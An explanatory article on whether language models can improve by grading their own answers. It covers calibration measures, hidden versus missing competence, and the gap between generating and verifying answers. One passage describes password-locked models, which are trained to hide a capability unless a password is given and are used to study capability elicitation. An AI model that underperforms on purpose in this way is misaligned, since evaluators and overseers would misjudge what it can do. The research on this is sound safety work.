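# Can a Language Model Gain a Missing Capability by Grading Its Own Answers?

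## What do self-grading and a missing capability mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Self-grading means that the model judges the correctness or quality of its own output, with no outside information about the right answer. In the simplest version, a person or program asks the model a question, then sends the question and answer back and asks whether the answer is correct. The same model is both the generator, which produces an answer, and the verifier, which judges it. The method is cheap because it needs no human marker or answer key, and it sometimes raises accuracy.

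Why self-grading should help is less obvious. If a model corrects an answer on a second look, it may have had the right answer all along, or the second look may simply have given it more computation. Knowing what happens when a model answers a question helps distinguish these explanations.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of making them. An algorithm merges the pairs of characters that most often appear next to each other, then keeps merging the results until most common words are single tokens and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

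At the core of the model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. As Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set it out, the function takes a list of tokens and returns one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

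P(token) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a number the user sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. A sampling procedure then picks one token, the program adds it to the list, and the function runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

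Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and, for simplicity, has only two possible tokens, "Sydney" with a score of 3 and "Canberra" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives Sydney 73% and Canberra 27%. With the same weights, a procedure that always takes the most likely token will answer Sydney every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will answer Canberra about once in four tries.

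Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and its weights shift to make the text that actually came next more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as fitting the distribution of language, which is different from stating only truths, and proves that a model fitted this way will make some kinds of errors even if its corpus contains none. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use example answers or reinforcement learning (rewarding some outputs over others) to shape how the pretrained model behaves. Post-training can teach new things, but much of what it does is make existing capabilities show up reliably when a user asks for them.

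A prompt, including a request for self-grading, changes the model's input and therefore its activations, the intermediate numbers that the function computes on the way to its scores. A good prompt can greatly change the answer, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before.

### Four uses of self-grading

People use a model's grades of its own answers in at least four ways, and a gain from one use is poor evidence about the others.

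The most direct use of self-grading is to choose among several samples. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to the same question, has the model grade each, and keeps the best. In the Australian example, five samples will include Canberra at least once about 79% of the time. A good verifier could therefore lift accuracy from 27% to about 79% without changing the weights, though it can only select from answers the model has generated. Researchers call the gain from such filtering the generation-verification gap.

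A model can also use self-grading to withhold doubtful answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If self-grading leads it to withhold 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, then 55 of the remaining 70 are right. Accuracy on the questions answered rises from 60% to 79%, but the number of correct answers falls by five. Users may well prefer this trade, but the model has not learned to answer any new questions. Simply asking a model to withhold doubtful answers is not enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of one of the paper's own authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual scoring of tests, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that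 rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

Revision goes further than either, since it can produce an answer that was not among the first samples. The model receives its earlier answer with an instruction to find and correct mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has no tools, retrieved text, hints or correctness labels to use. But revision also takes more computation because the model generates more text, and that alone may explain an improved answer. A fair test has to give the same extra computation to a model that only answers again or reasons for longer.

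Finally, a developer can use the verdicts as labels for further training, either by keeping the approved answers as examples to imitate or by turning the grades into rewards. Only this use changes the model's weights, so a wrong grade can do lasting harm by pushing the model towards the same mistake next time, whereas in best-of-N it spoils only one answer.

In all of these uses, the model grades candidates it produced itself. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) contrasts this with the case where a user proposes an answer and asks the model to confirm it. A user may propose anything, whereas a self-grading model sees wrong candidates only as often as it produces them, and these are errors it found plausible enough to produce. The share of candidates that are correct also affects the verifier's score. If nine in ten are correct, a verifier that approves everything scores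 90%. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on correct candidates and accuracy on incorrect ones, which gives the same verifier only 50%.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried" (their quotation marks). They treat the weights as the model, and the prompt and sampling procedure as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. A model can fail under poor conditions and still have the capability, just as an expert who misjudges a vase in the dark still has the expertise. A model can also give a correct answer without having the capability. If it is told to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but that doesn't show it can add.

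Not every prompt is acceptable as a background condition, because a prompt can contain the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively supply the capability. By this definition, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, whether by prompting, sampling or light training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks, better elicitation made more difference than moving to another version of the model.

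With this in hand, a wrong answer can have at least three quite different causes.

**Hidden competence is competence that a model has but does not show.** The model that answers "Sydney" may have been trained on thousands of documents that mention Canberra, and may name it correctly when the question is asked in another form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common this is for facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the graded attempts completed it correctly. To test whether the model could use the fact, they asked four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction, and required success on all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered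 without reasoning first, they failed the four-question test on 25–33%.

Those storage figures are probably too high for facts in general, since developers likely favour Wikipedia as training material. The gap between storage and use is harder to dismiss, though some of it comes from requiring four successes out of four.

**The model has the parts but needs more steps to combine them.** A model asked to give the product of 1,234 × 5,678 at once may know every single-digit product and the rule for carrying and still get it wrong, because the answer depends on many small results at the same time. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) explain this dependence in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. If the digits are numbered from the right, starting at zero, digit k of the product comes from adding all products of a digit i from one number and a digit j from the other where i + j = k, plus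 the carry from the previous column. The last digit of the total is digit k, and the rest is carried. For the thousands digit here, the column sum is 20 + 18 + 14 + 8 = 60 and the incoming carry is 6, which makes 66, so the digit is 6 and 6 is carried. That incoming carry depends on all the columns to the right, so this one digit draws on ten of the sixteen partial products. A model that writes from left to right must produce the leading 7 of 7,006,652 before it has written down any of these results.

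Writing out the reasoning before answering, called chain of thought, removes the difficulty. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token requires one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes each pass as a shallow computation in which information travels at most one step per layer. In its account, the tokens already written carry results from one pass to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a logical circuit with T gates can solve, including problems it cannot solve without those steps.

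These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, whereas four-digit multiplication has a small, fixed size. Bai and colleagues found that a tiny two-layer transformer could do it with 100% accuracy without writing out the steps, provided that its training began with written steps and gradually removed them. The same architecture trained directly on questions and answers got less than 1% right. So a model's inability to multiply in one step may be due to its training as much as its architecture.

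The example depends on the condition "in one step". In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, up to a pair of nine-digit numbers, but the test did not stop them from working through the steps. A claim that a model can or cannot multiply means little unless we know whether written working is allowed.

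**The model never learned the facts or the procedure.** Suppose the organisers of a village raffle wrote the six-digit winning number in a notebook and never published it. A model can't produce the number through reasoning or in response to a better-worded question, and a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. This is a case of missing competence, as is an unpublished code whose rules neither appear in the training material nor follow from anything in it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the contrast in terms of probability, with tasks where success has effectively zero probability at one end and tasks that a model solves reliably at the other. Many tasks fall in between, and a lucky guess does not turn a task of the first kind into one of the second.

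A model can lack a capability even when the relevant facts are public. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for the winning numbers of the American lottery Mega Millions from 2002 to 2024. These numbers are public, but few people write about them after the draw, and the models did not become reliable at both producing and verifying them for any year. Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

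The causes are not always clearly distinct. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models stored but could not otherwise use, even though recalling a single fact does not seem to take many steps. Wrong answers also look alike whatever their cause. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that an answer marked wrong may be correct but missing from the answer key.

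### Three senses of "absent"

People often describe a capability as "absent from pretraining", which can mean that the relevant material did not occur in the training data, that the trained weights do not hold the capability, or that the model does not display it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these stages by tracing knowledge from the training corpus through a model's internal state and its probabilities to its final answer. Knowledge can be present at any one of these stages and absent at any other.

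A model's weights can lack something that was in its training data, either because a fact occurred once and left no usable trace or because later training on other subjects overwrote it. A model can also have a capability in its weights that doesn't show in its behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Anyone without the password would see a model fail to write working code and wrongly conclude that it had not learned how.

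A model can also show a capability that is missing from its training data. For example, a model that has learned how to multiply can compute the exact product of two long numbers even if that product never appeared in any document. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, on school mathematics problems with altered names and numbers. After reinforcement learning, the largest version solved 83% of them on the first attempt. Absence from the data is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an arbitrary fact, such as the raffle number, because nothing else in the data implies it.

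Each sense of "missing" requires different evidence. Showing absence from the data requires searching the training corpus, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models. Even for open models the search is imperfect. Ye and colleagues, for example, matched exact strings, which misses paraphrases. The search must also cover post-training data, which may contain a fact that the pretraining data lacked. Absence from behaviour is easy to observe for one prompt but very hard to establish for all prompts. Absence from the weights is the hardest to show, and researchers test for it indirectly by varying prompts, training the model lightly, and measuring its internal state and scores (with probes and logit margins).

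Questions about self-grading differ in which of these absences they put to the test.

| Question | Sense of "absent" at issue |
|---|---|
| Can a pretrained model recognise its own wrong answers? | Behaviour: the right answer did not appear, but the weights may hold signs of the error |
| When is judging an answer easier than producing one? | Behaviour: a fact may be absent when the model answers and present when it judges |
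| What can self-grading not add, even in principle? | Weights: neither generator nor verifier has the needed information |
| How can hidden competence be told from missing competence? | Behaviour against weights |
| What happens when the material was never in the training data? | Data |
| Does asking a model to check and revise its answer help? | Behaviour, under the first prompt |
| Why do models misjudge their own answers? | Behaviour: a sound verdict fails to appear, whether or not the weights could support one |
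| What can supply a capability that is missing? | Weights: the remedy must change them or bring in help from outside |

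## Can a pretrained model recognise its own wrong answers?

A pretrained model can often recognise its own wrong answers, though much depends on the kind of question and on how researchers obtain the model's judgement. Some of the early evidence was anecdotal and came from arguments about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 lacked the post-training that makes later models follow instructions, so users wrote the beginning of a text and let the model continue it.

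### Nonsense questions

In 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 a prompt of five ordinary questions with correct answers, then added new questions. He reported in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that the model correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but also answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker noted that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt and that this prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions, but critics shared the answers as proof that the model was stupid.

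GPT-3 began to reject nonsense questions after Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added instructions to its prompt. The prompt explained that the AI answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that, when asked how many bonks are in a quoit, the model gave a probability of 36% to "yo" as the next token and 17.5% to "A". Choosing "A" still led to the invented answer that a quoit has two bonks.

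The same post tested a longer prompt at a temperature of zero, so that GPT-3 always gave its most probable reply. The model caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones, a balanced accuracy of 87%. The one nonsense question it answered was how to calculate the volume of a square. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it had no way to answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

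These totals slightly overstate the model's ability. In the first version of the prompt, both questions that began with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" It accepted the question once the prompt contained two sensible "How" questions, and the total counts this as a success. The total also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled a nonsense example about rocks learning to play the piano. It was therefore at least partly matching words.

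The argument came back in 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3's absurd answers showed it was hollow beneath its flashy surface. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gave a newer version of GPT-3 the "yo be real" instruction and found that it could reliably tell their nonsense questions from real ones. Other users got mixed results. For example, the model answered "yo be real" when one user asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, which is an obscure but sensible question.

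Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist, suspected that GPT-3 was separating usual questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Davis added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", and published every question tried with the new prompt. GPT-3 wrongly replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets), and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. But it distinguished correctly between two questions about the prophet Amos, replying "I don't know" when asked for his mother's name and "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. It answered seven questions outright and got five right. Davis concluded that the model did better than chance on a very small sample but was certainly not reliable.

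A comment on the LessWrong post explains why the instruction makes the task so much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so suppose a model starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a given question is nonsense. To become 80% confident that it is, the model needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000. If the prompt says that some questions will be nonsense, the starting probability might be one in three, and the evidence only needs to multiply the odds by eight. Simple clues, such as two words that rarely occur together, could provide that much evidence.

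Asking a model to grade its own answer similarly implies that the answer may be wrong. If the model responds by rejecting more answers, it will catch more errors even if it is no better at telling which answers are wrong, but it will also reject more correct answers. Balanced accuracy accounts for these mistaken rejections.

### The balanced-parentheses dispute

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if every closing one matches an earlier opening one and none is left over, so (()) is balanced and ()) is not. In 2020 Arthur Breitman used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, to stage a lesson in which a character called John had to learn to recognise balanced sequences. John kept making mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested that GPT-3 might be able to do the task but was predicting that John could not. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a story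 about a struggling pupil tends to continue with more mistakes. Yudkowsky, who did not expect to have to pay, offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could establish whether this had happened.

Other readers thought the simpler explanation was that GPT-3 had not learned the task. One counted John's answers and found 18 right out of 32. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The same reader pointed out that Breitman had edited out some inaccurate feedback from the teacher, a character who was supposed to know the rule. Another user rewrote the scene around a calculator and then a computer running Python, where a poor pupil's mistakes would be out of place, and still got unreliable results.

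However, a user with a different prompt got correct verdicts on all four short sequences. This is also weak evidence, since four random guesses would all be right one time in sixteen.

A score near 50% doesn't show whether a model can do the task, because a model that could do it might also write a pupil who gets half the answers right. As a better test, one commenter proposed putting the same question to a character described as clever and to one described as dim, then comparing the probabilities of the correct answer. A large difference would suggest that the role was lowering the model's score. A score far below 50% would also indicate that the model has some information about the right answers, since it couldn't consistently avoid them otherwise.

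Rai, Moran and colleagues later found an explanation that neither side had offered, though in other models. Their paper, *Failure by Interference* (2025), studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters that made mistakes with parentheses when writing code. Some components inside a model reliably promoted the correct token while others promoted wrong ones, and the model made errors when the faulty components outweighed the sound ones. Steering the models towards the sound components raised the accuracy of some from 0% to around 100%. This shows that a model can score zero and still contain a mechanism that works, although it doesn't establish what happened in GPT-3.

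### Presence but not absence

Many people concluded from these cases that a success shows that a model has a capability, while a failure shows only that one prompt didn't work. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about prompts for fiction, made almost the same point. The writer Gwern Branwen said that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The sampling settings matter as well as the prompt's wording. According to a comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, some of GPT-3's widely shared mistakes arose because the model always gave its most probable answer, as in the Sydney example.

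I think the asymmetry between success and failure is sound, but both halves need qualifying. A success shows that a model has a capability only if luck and hints in the prompt can't explain it, and a model can often answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck. Repeated failure is still evidence that the capability is missing. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and each prompt has a 30% chance of bringing it out if it is there. After ten failures with independent prompts, the probability that the model has it falls from 50% to about 3%. In practice, ten prompts by the same person are far from independent, so the real probability should be higher than 3%, but still below 50%.

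### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested how often a model recognises its mistakes, across several tasks and model sizes. They built on earlier studies of how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. They used four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and, apart from one side experiment, no post-training.

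Their main measure is called P(True). The model first answers a question at a temperature of 1. A program then puts the question and answer into a new prompt, asks whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and records the probability the model gives to "(A)". If the proposed answer is that George Washington was the first American president, and the model gives "(A)" a probability of 90%, then P(True) is 0.9. The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own.

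Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs, and a task called Lambada, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. P(True) can therefore help decide which answers to withhold.

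With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding examples made it much better calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 were correct. The examples improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by less, which suggests that it already had most of the relevant information and that the examples mainly taught it how to use the scale. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, which fits the idea that a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible.

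Performance improved further when the prompt listed five of the model's sampled answers before asking about one of them. If the list for the third American president contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the repetition suggests that Jefferson is correct. The gain was large on short answers and smaller on programs and maths problems. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra sampling rather than from closer inspection, because a simple program could also count which answer occurs most often.

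Showing a model several answers is different from making it choose between them. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that when models chose among their own samples, the chosen answers were among the most accurate. But in five of six comparisons, the confidence scores from this method were the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Judging answers one at a time gave better confidence scores.

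### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers, checked them against the answer key, and trained the model to predict the fraction that were correct. Unlike P(True), P(IK) therefore depends on outside information during training.

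The table gives the largest model's results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python and Lambada |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
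| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Training on trivia alone generalised well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because the scores were too low. On Lambada, for example, they were uniformly low.

P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is in general, rather than what this particular model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right, so the score reflects some self-knowledge, but not much.

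The score responds to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. Misleading hints to maths problems also raised the score somewhat.

Later work supports the finding that pretrained models are well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that they are calibrated on the meaning of an answer as well as its wording, even with under a billion parameters, if they answer without written reasoning. Post-training and chain of thought can both damage this calibration. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the idea behind P(IK) and adds that training a model to predict its success may change the capability being predicted.

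### Predicting what a judge will say

Many requests, such as one for advice, have no answer key. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a pretrained model could predict the marks that another model would give its answers. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, answered open-ended requests and marked itself from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then marked the same answers. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with this formula:

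calibration = (1 − MAE / 9)²

MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the two sets of marks. "Calibration" here means agreement with the judge rather than with the facts. With a few examples in the prompt but no special training, the model scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks, an average gap of roughly 2.6 marks at the lowest score and 1.5 at the highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model largely has this ability before any training for it.

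The lower scores are less impressive than they look. If the judge's marks were spread evenly from 0 to 9, a model that gave itself 5 for everything would score at least 0.52. Qwen scored below that on two of the three benchmarks (0.504 and 0.517). Zhang and colleagues compare it with random guessing, which is easier to beat than a sensible constant. Their two published case studies add to the doubt. The model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle (one with its magazine behind the trigger) in one, and gave poor advice about a crashing flashcard program in the other. It gave itself the same five marks both times, including 8 for correctness, where the judge gave 1 and 2.

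Zhang and colleagues improved the model's calibration by alternating reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and accurate self-marking, with a second phase that taught the model the judge's actual marks. Calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on a separate test set, and to 0.61 on the two weak benchmarks. The model also agreed better with two judges that weren't used in training. The training used only 160 different prompts, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign that they were eliciting an ability rather than teaching one. But it went through those prompts 15 times, with eight answers per prompt each time, so the model may have received external feedback from the judge on as many as 19,200 answers.

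Predicting a judge's marks differs from knowing what is correct. Only one of the five marks concerns correctness, and a model can estimate an answer's verbosity without knowing whether the answer is true. In the AK-47 case, the model overrated its answer's correctness by seven points and would still score 0.39 by the formula. The judges can also be wrong. All three were language models, and a model that learns to predict them may learn any misconceptions they share. The results are better evidence that a pretrained model has some information about how others will rate its writing than that it can detect its own factual errors.

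### Does asking add anything to the original probabilities?

A model already assigns a probability to its answer when it produces it, so asking it to check the answer is useful only if the check adds information beyond that probability. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

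Phalod compared P(True) with two scores that don't require the model to review its answer. One is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other is their average. The choice matters because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The short answer has the higher sum (−1.39 against −2.04), but the long one has the higher average (−0.51 against −0.69). In each case Phalod converted the scores into probabilities across the options and took the highest as the model's confidence.

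The table shows how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC again), using Phalod's default prompt.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
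| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

P(True) clearly beat both alternatives for three of the five models on the science questions, but it lost to the simple sum for all five on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may well produce it and then grade it as correct, although Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. The wording of the verification prompt also mattered more on TruthfulQA, where changing it moved Qwen-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

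Even on the science questions, P(True) had only a modest practical advantage over the sum. When Qwen-7B had to keep its error rate to 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using the sum and under 1% using the average. With a 20% limit, it could answer 67% using P(True) and 68% using the sum. For Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B, the sum gave the better overall trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

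Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about pretrained models. First, most of these models had gone through post-training. Second, P(True) was used to score the option with the highest average log-probability, which is not necessarily what the model would have written freely, so some of the errors it detected may have come from that selection rule. The sum was also used to select the answers it scored, so the two measures did not always score the same answer.

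P(True) can also fail when a model has useful information about its errors. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on questions about tables and found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True). For the Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507, but the confidence that the model stated in words scored 0.812. Testing only P(True) would have led to the wrong conclusion that this model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

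## When is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Self-grading is based on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of only some tasks, and even on those, a particular model may be a poor judge.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between judging and producing.

Judging an answer to a factual question can be easier than producing one because it takes recognition rather than recall. Someone who can't remember the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar advantage, because a verdict is a choice between a couple of tokens, such as True and False, while an answer is a sequence of tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, and the model can go wrong at each one. The advantage is smaller when the wrong candidates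 are plausible. For example, "London" is much harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana".

A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes a long search but checking one takes a few steps. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning to finding a route through a network, where each point is an intermediate conclusion and each link is a valid inference. The generator has to find a route from the question to the answer, while the verifier only has to check the links of one route. With ten steps and four plausible options at each, there are about a million routes to search but only ten links to check. The checks have to be reliable, because a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps will reject about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

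Aesthetic gaps arise when quality is easier to judge than to produce. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mystery story with an unpredictable ending, which is hard to write but fairly easy to recognise. These gaps are the hardest to measure because there is no answer key to check the model's verdict against.

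### What P versus NP implies

The usual argument for a computational gap comes from P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs of people, which takes a computer a moment. Nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one.

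If P and NP are different, some problems are harder to solve than to check. Davidson and colleagues say this is provable for many problems, which overstates what is known about problems in NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but P versus NP is still open.

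Even a proof that P ≠ NP would have very little bearing on a particular language model. It would concern the best possible algorithms on the hardest cases, as problems grow without limit, whereas a model runs whatever procedure it has learned on a problem of a particular size. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks that solve the problems people care about, in which case producing answers would be easy in practice. A model can also fail at checking when a simple method exists, because it never learned the method or makes mistakes carrying it out. The argument also doesn't apply to arbitrary facts. A model can't find a stranger's birthday by searching through possible dates, and confirming a proposed date takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

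### How much filtering can gain

Suppose a model produces many answers to a question, and a share p of them is correct. The verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Of all the answers, a share pt is then both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is both wrong and accepted. So:

accuracy among accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.1, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, then out of 1,000 answers, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 80 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 900 wrong answers. Filtering therefore raises accuracy from 10% to 80 out of 260, or about 31%. Most of the accepted answers are still wrong, even though the verifier judges both correct and wrong answers accurately 80% of the time.

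If t = f, the formula reduces to p and filtering does not improve accuracy. For example, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers is useless if it also accepts 95% of wrong ones. If f is larger than t, filtering lowers accuracy.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, so in the example the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9. A strict verifier with t = 0.08 and f = 0.02 would give the same accuracy as the lenient one, but would take ten times as many samples to leave the same number of answers. The accuracy after filtering also depends on the starting accuracy, p. With t/f = 4, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, or from 90% to 97%. When p is close to zero, most of the answers that even a good verifier accepts are wrong.

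This also shows why it isn't enough for a model to be more accurate at judging than at producing. Pang and colleagues asked three sizes of FLAN-T5, an early instruction-trained model from Google, to write a sentence using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then to judge whether the sentence met that requirement. The smallest model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time. The middle one scored 39% and 54%, and the largest 60% and 66%. Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that judging is easier than producing. But if the models were judging the same sentences that people had marked, rejecting every sentence would have been correct 73% of the time for the smallest model and 61% for the middle one, which is better than either model's own judging.

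A more practical test had mixed results. A FLAN-T5 model answered questions from 12 reasoning tasks, judged each answer, and answered again if it had judged the first one wrong. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points on one logic task and fell by 3 on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The average gain was under 2 points.

Both t and f also vary with the question and the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers accept correct answers more often on easier problems, and that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A better generator therefore raises p but also tends to raise f, which cancels some of the benefit of filtering.

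### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what filtering gains across seven families of open-weight models. They define the generation-verification gap as:

gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering

In the worked example, the gap is 31 − 10 = 21 percentage points. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most 1 point, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over questions:

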